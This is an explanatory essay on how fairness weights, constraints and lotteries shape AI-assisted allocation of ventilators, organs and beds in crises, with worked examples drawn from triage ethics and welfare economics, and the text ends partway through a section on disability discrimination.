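# AI allocation decisions in crises: fairness weights, moral judgement and who sets the priorities

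## Scarcity, triage and the parts of an allocation decision

A hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whoever chooses between them makes an allocation decision, which determines who receives a good when there is not enough for everyone with a claim to it. Health services make such decisions about organs, intensive care beds and vaccines, and governments make them about relief money and places on support programmes. Software already contributes to many of these decisions by predicting how claimants will fare, and in some schemes it also ranks them.

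Suppose, with invented figures, that one of the two patients is 72, has a 60% chance of surviving on the ventilator and would then live about ten more years. The other is 45, has a 30% chance because the illness is more advanced, and would then live about thirty more years. The expected benefit of a treatment is the chance that it works multiplied by the good it does if it works. Measured in years of life, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the older patient and 0.3 × 30 = 9 for the younger. Measured in lives saved, it is higher for the older patient, at 0.6 compared with 0.3.

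Both factors in the calculation are well established in medical ethics. The American Medical Association's code of ethics lists the likelihood and expected duration of benefit as proper grounds for allocation, along with urgency and change in quality of life. It rules out social worth and the patient's own contribution to the illness. It does not require physicians to multiply these factors, and it leaves open how a small chance of many years compares with a good chance of a few.

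### Triage and crisis standards of care

Triage is the ranking of patients for treatment when staff, time or equipment cannot serve them all. In *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, Iserson and Moskop (2007) say that triage requires resources to be at least modestly scarce, a health worker to assess each patient, and that worker to follow an established plan or set of criteria. The last condition distinguishes triage from improvised choice. It also means that somebody wrote the plan or criteria in advance, often long before and far from the bedside, and Iserson and Moskop treat this "triage planning" as a separate activity.

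Most triage decides only the order of treatment. In an emergency department, a nurse sends the most urgent cases ahead, and everyone else can still be treated later. Rules that suit this setting can do badly when supplies run out. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* makes this point about START, a common protocol for accidents and disasters, which sorts casualties by their current vital signs without considering what resources are left. When resources are scarce, treating the worst cases first can use up the supply on people with little chance of survival, while others who had a good chance die.

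American planners use the term "crisis standards of care" for the rules that replace ordinary bedside practice when an emergency exhausts a health system's resources. Under the 2009 definition, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2010), a state government formally declares that crisis operations are in effect, which gives health workers specific powers and protections while they allocate scarce resources. The committee behind the definition called the change "a forced choice". A hospital that carries on as usual still ends up allocating its ventilators, very probably with more deaths. The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2012) describes a continuum from conventional through contingency to crisis care, along which the emphasis moves from the individual patient to the whole community. It recommends that planners agree beforehand on the indicators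 that show a shift is coming and the triggers that bring the new rules into force.

A crisis differs from routine rationing, such as the permanent shortage of donor organs, in ways that matter for software. There is little time, and the data are poor. *How Will AI Shape the Future of Pandemic Response?* (Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2025) describes policymakers who had to act within hours during COVID-19. It cites an estimate that the United States was detecting only one case in ten to one in twenty in March 2020. It also reports that some Italian regions ran out of intensive care beds while others had beds to spare, with no central system for moving patients.

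Mistakes are also harder to undo. A jobseeker who misses a training course may get a place on the next one, but a patient who is denied a ventilator may die before another is free. Doctors may also consider reallocating a ventilator that is already in use. *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* separates triage before treatment starts from "ex-post" triage, in which doctors stop one patient's intensive care to treat a new arrival.

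Haste and bad data in a crisis are the reasons to write allocation rules in advance, but the record of doing so is mixed. Romney, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, searched for every US state's plan as COVID-19 arrived. They found 31, of which 16 had clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility. According to Trump and colleagues, many hospitals fell back on ad hoc criteria or subjective judgement about whom to admit to intensive care. An algorithm written in advance would at least be consistent, but it would apply its designers' priorities to a situation they had not seen.

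### Predicting, weighing and acting

Giving the ventilator to one of the two patients involves three tasks. The first is predicting what will happen to each patient with and without the machine. The second is weighing those outcomes against each other. The third is acting, which means connecting one patient to the machine and dealing with the consequences for the other.

The 60% prediction is a factual claim, which a hospital can check against its records by seeing whether about sixty in every hundred such patients survived. Whether a 60% chance of ten years should count for more than a 30% chance of thirty is a value judgement, and medical bodies have made it differently. *Pluralism and Allocation of Limited Resources* (Wilkinson, 2023) compares guidelines from the COVID-19 pandemic. The French society for anaesthesia and intensive care aimed first to minimise deaths and only then to maximise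 years of life, so the 72-year-old would get the ventilator. Belgian guidelines prioritised patients by medical urgency and raised the possibility of a lottery between those of similar urgency, though a later version dropped the lottery. Doctors following the French and Belgian guidelines could therefore choose different patients even if they agreed on every number in the example.

The history of battlefield medicine also shows that the order of treatment depends on what planners want treatment to achieve. Napoleon's surgeon Larrey put the most dangerously wounded first. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson proposed deferring both those with slight wounds and those whose wounds would probably be fatal even with treatment. Some planners in the First World War wanted the lightly wounded treated early so that they could return to the fighting. Iserson and Moskop, who trace this history,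 also recount that in 1943 American military doctors in North Africa gave their first penicillin to soldiers with gonorrhoea ahead of soldiers with infected wounds, because those with gonorrhoea could return to duty. Medical knowledge improved over that century and a half, but the improvement does not explain these changes in priority.

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes a prediction task from a decision task. In its example, an employment agency estimates who will still be out of work in six months. The estimate does not settle who should get a place on a support programme. The agency might favour people in the greatest hardship, bring everyone up to a minimum, or reward past contributions.

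In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) represent prediction and decision as separate functions. The function *f* turns a person's observed attributes *X* into a prediction *Ŷ* = *f*(*X*), and *d* turns that prediction into a decision *D* = *d*(*Ŷ*). They argue that fairness is a property of the whole system and never of *f* alone, because an unused prediction harms nobody. They assign the two functions to different roles, which in practice are often in different departments or companies. The decision-maker's role can also be divided, for example between a state committee that sets the weights a year before the emergency and a triage officer who applies them during it, with or without the freedom to depart from them.

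Predicting outcomes also involves value judgements, because someone has to choose what to predict and which errors to tolerate. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026) shows this for heart transplants. Researchers usually grade survival predictors by the C-index, roughly the share of all pairs of patients that the predictor puts in the right order. Suppose one heart is available for five patients who would live 20, 5, 4, 3 and 2 years after a transplant, and it goes to the patient ranked first. A predictor that ranks them 5, 4, 20, 3, 2 gets eight of the ten pairs right but gives the heart to someone who would live five years. Ranking them 20, 2, 3, 4, 5 gets only four pairs right, but the heart goes to the patient who would live 20 years. The paper proves that a predictor's accuracy at the top of the list guarantees a certain quality of allocation, and that its C-index does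 not.

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) points out that when a resource is very scarce and predictions are uncertain, a gap in predictive quality between two populations can become a large gap in what they receive. Poorer medical records for one group may be enough to cause this. This counts against a strong reading of Scantamburlo and colleagues, on which a predictor cannot be unfair until someone uses it, because a predictor that is unreliable for one group will serve that group badly under most allocation rules.

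A ranking does not show which predictions and moral judgements produced it. Suppose a screen in the intensive care unit lists a 45-year-old above a 72-year-old. The order may reflect a decision to count years of life instead of lives, or the system may count lives and have overestimated the younger patient's chance of survival. A doctor who objects would need a moral argument in the first case and clinical evidence in the second, but she cannot tell from the list which case she faces. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* notes that when an algorithm returns the allocation directly, prediction and allocation are both still present but implicit.

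### Four kinds of system

A fixed score is a formula, written in advance, that turns each claimant's data into a number. Ventilator rules such as the University of Pittsburgh's framework are examples, as is the British scheme for donor livers. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone and then to patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). The new scheme uses one model to predict survival on the waiting list and another to predict survival after a transplant. According to *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), the score is predicted survival with the transplant minus predicted survival without it, calculated from seven facts about the donor and 21 about the recipient. The value judgement lies in that subtraction, as an example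 with three invented patients shows.

| Patient | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Gain | Comes first if the rule is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 11 | 5 | longest survival afterwards |
| Q | 1 | 4 | 3 | greatest urgency |
| R | 3 | 10 | 7 | greatest gain |

Smaller choices in such a formula can matter as much. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue that seemingly minor technical decisions left some younger patients apparently unable to get a liver, however ill they were.

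An optimiser starts from a stated objective, such as the expected number of lives saved, and searches for the division of the whole supply that best meets it. Its choice can differ from that of a simple score when claimants need different amounts. Suppose a surgical team has six hours and four patients who will die without surgery. One needs all six hours and has a 90% chance of survival with surgery, while the other three need two hours each and have a 60% chance. Operating on the first patient gives 0.9 expected survivors and operating on the other three gives 1.8, so the optimiser chooses the three, even though the first has the best individual chance. The value judgement lies in the objective and any limits placed on it. Moskop and Iserson (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part II*, observe that a disaster plan may aim to save the most lives and a military plan to return the most soldiers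 to duty. Stating the objective openly at least lets people dispute it. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, recounts how early drafts of new American kidney rules, begun in 2003, sought mainly to maximise the years of life gained from transplants. A 2008 proposal of that kind would have favoured younger recipients overall, and the debate included equity by race and age.

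A third approach, preference learning, is to train a model on people's choices. Researchers show respondents pairs of patients, ask who should be treated, and estimate the priorities that best reproduce the answers. The designer still makes value judgements when deciding whom to ask, which facts about the patients to show and how to combine the answers of people who disagree. The choice of answer options also matters. In a British survey that Wilkinson describes, about 20% of respondents chose to toss a coin between two patients 15 years apart in age, and in several scenarios about 40% did so when one patient had a greater disability. Without the coin option, those people would have to pick a patient, and the model would treat their picks as real preferences. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reviews kidney studies which found that individual answers are also unstable.

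The newest option is to describe the patients to a language model, an AI system trained on text, and ask for a recommendation. Researchers at UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* project in Toronto simulated a liver transplant selection committee using several language-model "agents" and report that it accurately identified patients likely to benefit. This is mainly a success at prediction, because the researchers had already chosen benefit as the criterion. When a user simply asks who should get the ventilator, the weight given to each consideration depends on the training text, the developer's later adjustments and the wording of the request. A hospital cannot look up the weight the system gives to a year of life, though experiments can estimate it from the answers.

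People can set the weights for any of these systems or let the system produce them. Letting the system produce them assumes that an AI system can make this kind of moral judgement, rather than just repeat the judgements in its formula or training data. In either case, the weights need a standard for judging them right or wrong, and the French and Belgian guidelines already disagree about a case with two patients and one machine. It also matters who has the authority to set the priorities, because they apply to people who never agreed to the rule. Moskop and Iserson remark that triage assigns patients to categories without asking for their consent.

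## What a fairness weight is

A fairness weight is a number that makes a unit of benefit count for more or less according to who receives it. Suppose a hospital has *m* ventilators and more than *m* patients who need one. Write bᵢ for the expected benefit of treating patient *i*, and wᵢ for that patient's fairness weight. The basic instruction to an optimiser is to choose the *m* patients who make this sum as large as possible:

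Σ wᵢ × bᵢ, added up over the patients who receive a ventilator.

If every weight is 1, the optimiser maximises total expected benefit. If a patient has a weight of 2, the decision-maker values one unit of benefit to that patient as much as two units to a patient with a weight of 1. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all of them doesn't change the choice.

A fairness weight has no meaning until somebody chooses the unit of benefit. The 72-year-old and the 45-year-old competing for one ventilator had expected benefits of 6 and 9 years of life, so an optimiser that counts years will choose the younger patient unless the older one's weight is more than 1.5 times as large. If it counts lives, the expected benefits are 0.6 and 0.3, and it will choose the older patient unless the younger one's weight is more than twice as large.

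Designers can derive the weights from how badly off people are, from the groups they belong to, or from the strength of their claims.

### Weights from how badly off people are

The usual method is to add up a concave function of how well off each person ends up, instead of adding up the benefits themselves. A concave function rises more and more slowly, as the square root does, so a gain counts for less the more its recipient already has. The best-known family is alpha-fairness, which *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives in this form, where uᵢ is how well off person *i* is:

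W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), if α is at least 0 and not equal to 1

W = Σ log uᵢ, if α = 1

With α = 0 this is a plain sum. As α grows it approaches maximin, which ranks allocations only by how well off the worst-off person is. The fairness weight on a small gain is the slope of the function, uᵢ^(−α), so one unit for a person at uᵢ is worth (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units for a better-off person at uⱼ. If one person has 2 units and another has 8, a unit for the first is worth 2 units for the second at α = 0.5, 4 units at α = 1 and 16 at α = 2.

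The British economist Anthony Atkinson used the same function to measure income inequality, with ε in place of α:

A = 1 − [mean of uᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / [mean of uᵢ]

At ε = 1 the numerator becomes the geometric mean. For incomes of 2 and 8, that mean is 4 and the ordinary mean is 5, so the index is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Someone who accepts ε = 1 would give up a fifth of the total income to have the rest divided equally.

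The slope at the starting point is usually a poor guide for medical treatments, because the gains are too large. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) derives the exact score for choosing *m* people, which is the value of the function with the treatment minus its value without. Suppose one patient would live 1 year untreated and 4 years treated, and another would live 9 and 16. The gains are 3 and 7 years, so the second patient comes first at α = 0. At α = 0.5 the patients tie, with scores of 2(√4 − √1) = 2 and 2(√16 − √9) = 2, and at any higher α the first patient comes first. At the tie, each year gained by the first patient counts about 2.3 times as much as each year gained by the second, whereas the ratio of the starting slopes is 3.

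The designer also has to decide what "badly off" means, because the formula does not settle this. If it means having few years left to live, both ventilator patients start from zero, since both would die without the machine. The function has no finite value at zero when α is 1 or more, so the score cannot separate them. If it means having lived few years so far, the patients start at 45 and 72, which favours the younger one.

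Choosing α is also hard, and *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) reports the general criticism that the appropriate value is often not apparent in advance. One response is to ask the public. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) surveyed 2,068 British adults about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They set the importance of raising someone from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked how important each higher step was. The median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. They estimated α at 0.48, which fits that answer closely, since (9/2)^0.48 is about 2.1 and 100/49 is about 2.0.

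The figure depends heavily on the method and on whether respondents understood the questions. Among the 21% who said the questions made no sense to them, the estimate was slightly below zero. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, it was 0.61. Layard and Oparina compare their result with a study that presented 300 British adults with gambles between levels of life satisfaction. On a scale where moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 was worth about 2 to 13 in that study and more than 50 in theirs. A hospital that applied α = 0.48 to years of life when allocating ventilators would be relying on a figure estimated for life satisfaction, using one of several possible methods.

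Using alpha-fairness also means accepting that inequality is a matter of ratios. At α = 1, the exchange rate between people with 1 and 2 years is 2, but between people with 11 and 12 years it is about 1.1. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) sets out two alternatives. The Kolm family uses absolute differences, so it would give both pairs the same exchange rate. The Gini family assigns weights by rank, so the worst-off person gets the same weight whether the next person is slightly or much better off.

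A threshold can also replace α. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes a rule that favours the worst-off until the sacrifice becomes too great and then maximises the total, and another that does the reverse. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) suggests that such a threshold may be easier to interpret than α, and a committee would probably find "five years of life" easier to debate than "α = 0.7". However, *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* notes that one such model ignores some differences among disadvantaged people. Apart from the worst-off person, exactly how well off they are makes no difference as long as they are within the threshold of that person.

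The weights may also need to change when crisis standards of care take effect. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, show that simply switching between a normal rule and a crisis rule can fail. To put numbers on their example, suppose one patient has a 20% chance of survival and another 60%, and a ventilator multiplies either chance by 1.5. The hospital measures welfare by average survival in a crisis and by the worst-off patient's chance in normal times. It declares a crisis when welfare is below 40%. Under the crisis rule, it treats the stronger patient, which raises average survival to 55%, so it lifts the declaration. Under the normal rule, it treats the weaker patient, whose chance rises only to 30%, so it declares a crisis again.

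Their solution is to blend the two measures, with welfare *v* defined so that it agrees with its own blend:

v = (1 − v) × average survival + v × worst-off patient's survival

In the example, this gives about 0.41 for treating the stronger patient and 0.39 for treating the weaker, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator. With more ventilators or fewer frail patients, the blend can favour the weakest instead. Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite family, in which priority for the worst-off grows as conditions worsen, and they mention education spending as an application. The mathematics therefore does not show that a crisis should reduce that priority.

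### Weights from groups and claims

The simplest group weight is a multiplier. Theoretical work on kidney exchange, where patients swap incompatible donors, has applied it to "highly sensitized" patients, whose blood is very unlikely to pass a compatibility test with a random donor's organ. According to *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017), these patients' median waiting time is about three times that of less sensitized patients, and an objective that maximises total benefit will generally neglect them. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) analyses a rule that adds a fixed percentage to the value of every transplant a highly sensitized patient receives.

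Suppose one set of swaps produces ten transplants, one of them for a highly sensitized patient, and another produces nine, three of them for such patients. The second set is chosen if the multiplier is above 1.5. This loses one transplant in ten, a proportion that kidney-exchange researchers call the "price of fairness". The multiplier also limits how large this loss can be. If it is 2, for example, the chosen set always has at least half the benefit of the best set. But a multiplier doesn't guarantee that any highly sensitized patient will get a transplant, because every set that includes one may lose more benefit elsewhere than the multiplier makes up for.

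*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) derives group weights from a formula instead of setting them by hand. When its parameter for aversion to unequal opportunity is zero, each group's weight equals its share of the population. As the parameter rises, weight shifts towards groups with lower expected welfare. Everyone in a group gets the same adjustment, including a well-off member of a poor group. A designer who combines group multipliers with a concave function may count the same disadvantage twice. The objective in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* at least makes this risk visible, because it keeps individuals' weights separate from the parameter for aversion to inequality.

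The philosopher John Broome bases fairness on claims. A person has a claim to a good when the reason for giving it to them is a duty owed to them. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that a claim can arise from need, a right or a debt of gratitude. The strength of a claim depends on what it is a claim to. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the 45-year-old's claim to the ventilator is stronger than the 72-year-old's. If they have a claim to medical treatment when ill, the difference in age does not matter.

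Broome's theory, as summarised in Sharadin's *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016), requires claims to be satisfied in proportion to their relative strength. If one claim is three times as strong as another, £1,000 of relief money would be divided into £750 and £250. A ventilator cannot be divided, so Broome proposes a weighted lottery, in this case with chances of 75% and 25%. Using the strength of each claim as its weight wᵢ and maximising the weighted sum would not follow Broome's theory, because the stronger claimant would get the ventilator every time if the benefits were equal. That breaks the second of two conditions that *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) takes from Broome, which are that stronger claims should bring better chances and that they should not completely override weaker ones.

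Critics object that nobody can measure claims precisely enough to say that one is three times as strong as another. This objection is more damaging for a lottery than for a weighted sum. A hospital choosing between the two ventilator patients by weighted years of life only has to know whether the ratio of their weights is above or below 1.5, but to run the lottery it needs the exact ratio.

### Constraints, priorities, reserves and lotteries

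Fairness can also enter an allocation without any weights. Suppose there are two beds and four patients. A and B come from a well-served district and would gain 10 and 8 units of benefit. C and D come from a neglected district and would gain 6 and 3. The table shows who gets the beds under different rules, and what happens if the treatment works only a tenth as well for C and D.

| Rule | Recipients (total benefit) | If C and D would gain 0.6 and 0.3 |
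|---|---|---|
| No weights | A and B (18) | A and B (18) |
| Weight of 1.5 for the neglected district | A and C (16) | A and B (18) |
| Constraint: at least one bed for each district | A and C (16) | A and C (10.6) |
| Strict priority for the neglected district | C and D (9) | C and D (0.9) |
| Tie-breaker in favour of the neglected district | A and B (18) | A and B (18) |
| One bed reserved for the neglected district, by draw | A, and C or D (14.5 on average) | A, and C or D (10.45 on average) |
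| Equal lottery among all four | Any two (13.5 on average) | Any two (9.45 on average) |

The weight changes the result only if the sacrifice is small enough, whereas the constraint applies however large the sacrifice is, so the weight needed to reproduce the constraint differs from case to case. In the first column, C replaces B if the weight is above 8/6, or about 1.3, and in the second the weight has to be above 13. Strict priority would need a weight above 3.3 in the first column and above 33 in the second, so no single weight is equivalent to it in every case. A tie-breaker sacrifices no benefit because it applies only when options are tied, which also means it rarely helps anyone.

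A reserve resembles the constraint here, but it has its own rule for choosing among eligible people, and its effect can depend on the order in which the beds are filled. If C were strong enough to win an open bed, that would satisfy a constraint of one bed per district, but a reserved bed filled afterwards would still go to D.

### Fairness tests in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use "fairness" for tests of predictors. A predictor is calibrated for each group if, for example, about 30% of the patients in every group who are given a 30% chance of survival do survive. It has equal error rates if it makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group, for example by wrongly predicting death for the same share of survivors. Both tests compare predictions with whether patients survived, and neither measures who received treatment.

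If the predictions for A, B, C and D are exactly right, the predictor passes both tests, but the unweighted rule still gives both beds to the well-served district. A weight of 1.5 moves a bed to C without changing any prediction. A hospital that dislikes the unweighted result therefore has no reason to distort accurate predictions, which doctors may also be using to advise families.

A fairness weight is a poor way to correct a bad predictor. If incomplete records make C's benefit look like 4 when it is 6, a weight of 1.5 only brings it back to 6, and B keeps the bed. A larger weight would give C the bed, but it would also give too much priority to everyone in the district whose records were accurate.

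Another common test, demographic parity, does apply to decisions, because it compares the proportion of each group that is selected. But it counts places instead of benefits, so one bed for each district satisfies it whether C gains 6 units or 0.6.

### Diamond's objection

The best-known argument for using a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) sets out its three assumptions: each individual's preferences between risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory, society's preferences obey them too, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. A somewhat stronger version of the last assumption makes all the weights positive.

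Diamond (1967) challenged the assumption about society in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. His example has one indivisible good and two identical people, A and B.

1. A and B have equal claims and would benefit equally, so giving the good to A is exactly as good as giving it to B.
2. If two outcomes are equally good, a lottery between them is exactly as good as either. This follows from the independence axiom of expected utility theory.
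3. Tossing a coin is therefore exactly as good as giving the good to A outright.
4. But tossing a coin is better, because it gives B a fair chance.

The last two statements contradict each other, so anyone who accepts the first and the fourth has to reject the second. The weighted sum has this problem. If the benefit is 10 and both weights are 1, giving the good to A is worth 10, a coin toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, and a draw in which A has a 99% chance is also worth 10.

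A concave function helps if the designer applies it to each person's expected benefit, but not if it is applied to final outcomes, because in every outcome one person has the good and the other does not. With square roots of expected benefits, giving the good to A scores √10 + √0, or about 3.2, and the coin toss scores √5 + √5, or about 4.5. In this reply to Diamond, the objective includes each claimant's chance of getting the good. The optimiser chooses a probability pᵢ for each claimant and maximises the alpha-fairness function of pᵢ × bᵢ. For one indivisible good and claimants who would otherwise have nothing, the best probabilities are proportional to bᵢ^((1−α)/α).

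| α | 45-year-old's chance (9 expected years) | 72-year-old's chance (6 expected years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 55% |

When α = 0.5, the weight produces a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to their expected benefit. Broome's proportional rule would require the same lottery if the strength of people's claims were proportional to their benefits. When α = 1, the choice is a coin toss, however much the benefits differ. When α is above 1, the person who would gain less gets the better chance, a policy few hospitals would want to defend.

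Fleurbaey explains in *Assessing risky social situations* that anyone who adds a preference for equality to Harsanyi's framework must give up either the Pareto principle, which requires society to follow unanimous individual preferences, or the assumption that society maximises expected utility. The reply to Diamond involves giving up the second. It then seems hard to explain why, if a coin toss is better than giving the good to A, it is not better to toss again after A has won.

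Epstein and Segal answer that A and B no longer have equal claims after the toss, because B has already had a fair chance. They give an example with two people, one indivisible unit of health worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. If social welfare is the product of the two people's expected utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money. Suppose person 1 wins. A planner who applied the formula again at this point would give all the money to person 2, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. A planner who still counts person 2's lost chance sticks to the plan. Allocation software therefore has to keep a record of the draw. A program that recalculates from the current state alone could undo its own lottery, and staff who can rerun the draw could repeat it until they get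 the result they want.

Epstein and Segal report that Harsanyi asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than the natural lottery of birth and life history that has already taken place. On this view, chance has already decided which of the two patients arrived sicker, so the hospital need not add another lottery. Epstein and Segal agree that a natural lottery can make an artificial one unnecessary, but their model does not specify when to start counting past chances. That is a moral question about whether falling ill counts as already having had one's chance. Whatever the answer, random selection also leaves less room for corruption and prejudice.

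Another reply keeps expected utility and changes the description of the outcomes. "A gets the ventilator after a fair draw" counts as a better outcome than "A gets the ventilator because the doctor said so", and the objective includes a bonus for the fair draw. The contradiction disappears, because the coin toss and the outright gift no longer lead to the same outcomes. A critic can fairly object that redescription would rescue the axioms from almost any counterexample. In an optimiser, though, the bonus limits how much expected benefit can be given up for fairness. If A would gain 10 and B would gain 8, a coin toss has an expected benefit of 9, so the optimiser tosses the coin only if the bonus is worth more than 1.

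Another version counts the value that patients place on having a chance. If a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney, because having a chance matters to people, then even an unweighted sum of benefits favours tossing a coin. The hospital would need some evidence that patients value chances this way.

### Fairness that cannot be traded

Weights and bonuses assume that enough benefit can always outweigh unfairness. Broome accepts this in *Kamm on fairness* (1998), where he argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that we should still save the five because the greater good overrides fairness. His theory also shows why fairness needs a limit. According to Piller, on this theory giving a scarce good to nobody treats equal claims perfectly equally, and a lottery is only second best because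 someone still goes without. An optimiser with a large enough bonus for equal treatment would therefore leave a scarce ventilator unused.

Other requirements do not look like quantities. The American Medical Association's rule against considering a patient's social worth excludes it entirely, rather than giving it a small weight. A designer can apply such a rule by removing the information from the optimiser's inputs, although other data may stand in for it, as a postcode can for income. Rights that protect people whatever the benefit to others can become constraints, which limit the optimiser to the allocations they permit. A strict ordering can represent the view that one aim always comes before another.

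These devices fail when absolute requirements conflict. Suppose one rule requires a bed for each district and another forbids treating anyone who would gain less than 1 unit. If C and D would gain 0.6 and 0.3, no allocation of the two beds satisfies both rules, and the optimiser will find no solution. Somebody then has to decide which rule to relax, and may find that neither was as absolute as it was thought to be.

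Some demands of fairness concern the reasons for an allocation rather than its result. One committee might give a patient a bed because she would benefit most, while another might give her the same bed because she is a hospital donor. The allocations are identical, so no constraint on who receives what can distinguish the two decisions. To meet these demands, the hospital has to control which facts the system and the committee may use, record the grounds for each decision, and give patients who lose out a way to challenge those grounds.

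## What theories of justice would tell a machine to do

Weights, constraints and lotteries implement a view about who should come first. Theories of distributive justice give reasons for holding one view over another, and their differences are easiest to see when nobody disputes the medical facts. Suppose three patients need the same ventilator and each will die without it. The figures are invented.

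| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years so far | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| Chance of survival on the ventilator | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Years ahead if saved | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| Quality of those years | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Expected life-years | 22.5 | 18 | 12 |
| Expected QALYs | 22.5 | 18 | 7.2 |

C is older than 15, but she has been ill since childhood, so her life so far amounts to only 15 healthy years. The last row counts quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts for less, 0.6 in C's case.

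If the aim is to save the most lives, B gets the ventilator, because B has the best chance of survival. If the aim is to save the most years of life, A gets it, with or without the adjustment for quality. If the aim is to help whoever has had the least healthy life, C gets it. An equal lottery would save (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.67 lives on average. A lottery in which each patient's chance of winning is proportional to their chance of survival would save 0.71. Both lotteries would save more lives than giving the ventilator to A or C, but fewer than giving it to B.

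A designer can also mix these aims. In the weighted sum described earlier, each patient's weight could depend on how few healthy years they have had, which gives this score:

expected life-years ÷ (healthy years so far)^g

When g is 0, the score is expected life-years and A comes first. As g rises, C catches up, and the two tie when 2^g = 22.5/12, or g ≈ 0.91. With quality-adjusted years, they tie when 2^g = 22.5/7.2, or g ≈ 1.64. B never leads, because A has had fewer healthy years than B and would gain more. For any g between 0.91 and 1.64, C's life depends on whether the designer multiplies her future years by 0.6, because doing so puts A ahead of her.

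Medical facts can't determine g, just as they can't determine whether to count lives or years. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) make the general point in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*: "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation."

### Maximising benefit

Utilitarians hold that the right choice is the one that produces the most good in total. The economist Alan Williams, a chief architect of the QALY, applied this to health care, arguing that a given improvement in health is equally valuable whoever gets it, and that a health service should provide it unless doing so prevents a greater improvement for someone else. The rule is impartial in one sense, because it depends only on what treatment would do for patients, not on who they are.

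Self-interest also supports it. Someone who wants to live as long as possible, and has an equal chance of turning out to be A, B or C, would prefer a rule that gives the ventilator to A. They would gain 7.5 more years on average under that rule, compared with 6 if the ventilator went to B and 4 if it went to C.

Utilitarians still have to choose what to count. Bioethics Today's *Pandemic Justice* separates triage, which aims at the fewest deaths, from maximisation, which aims at the most years of life. It argues that justice required triage during COVID-19 because scarcity was not yet extreme enough to justify maximisation. Persad and colleagues give an example in which the two aims conflict. A hospital can save either one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten. They say it is unclear which choice is right.

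The philosopher John Harris rejects counting years at all. In his *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), six patients would each gain one year from treatment. A seventh, George, would gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much as treating any one of the others. George's operation yields more QALYs for the money, so under the QALY rule he receives money that could have saved five people. Harris grants that each of the seven might prefer seven years to one for themselves, but he argues that this does not commit the other six to agreeing that George should live and they should die. The QALY rule takes a preference about one's own life and applies it to a choice between people.

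Harris also quotes a BBC calculation that £200,000 would buy 10 QALYs from kidney dialysis, 266 from hip replacements or 1,197 from anti-smoking campaigns. A health authority that maximised QALYs would fund the campaigns and leave the kidney patients to die.

His best-known objection concerns disability. Suppose a fourth patient, D, has the same chance of survival as C and the same years ahead, but in full health. D's expected benefit is 12 QALYs and C's is 7.2, so D comes first, and would still come first if D's chance of survival were only 0.37. Harris calls this "double jeopardy", because C's illness first makes her life harder and then counts against saving it.

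Defenders of QALYs reply that the score measures the treatment, not the person. *Disability, discrimination and death* takes up the bioethicist Dan Brock's worry that such scoring conflicts with people's equal moral worth. It gives the example of Betty, a patient who could have either of two treatments. The one that left her with a worse quality of life would be worth less to her, but receiving it would not make her life less valuable. This answers the charge that a score of 0.6 insults C. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that C will die because she is disabled, and that the same will happen whenever her rival is healthy.

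### Can an allocation rule avoid disability discrimination?

Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, argue that every way of avoiding the disability objection has another unwelcome result. In their example, Alice and Beth are 20 and have caught a disease that will soon kill them. There are enough resources to treat only one of them, and there are three possible treatments.

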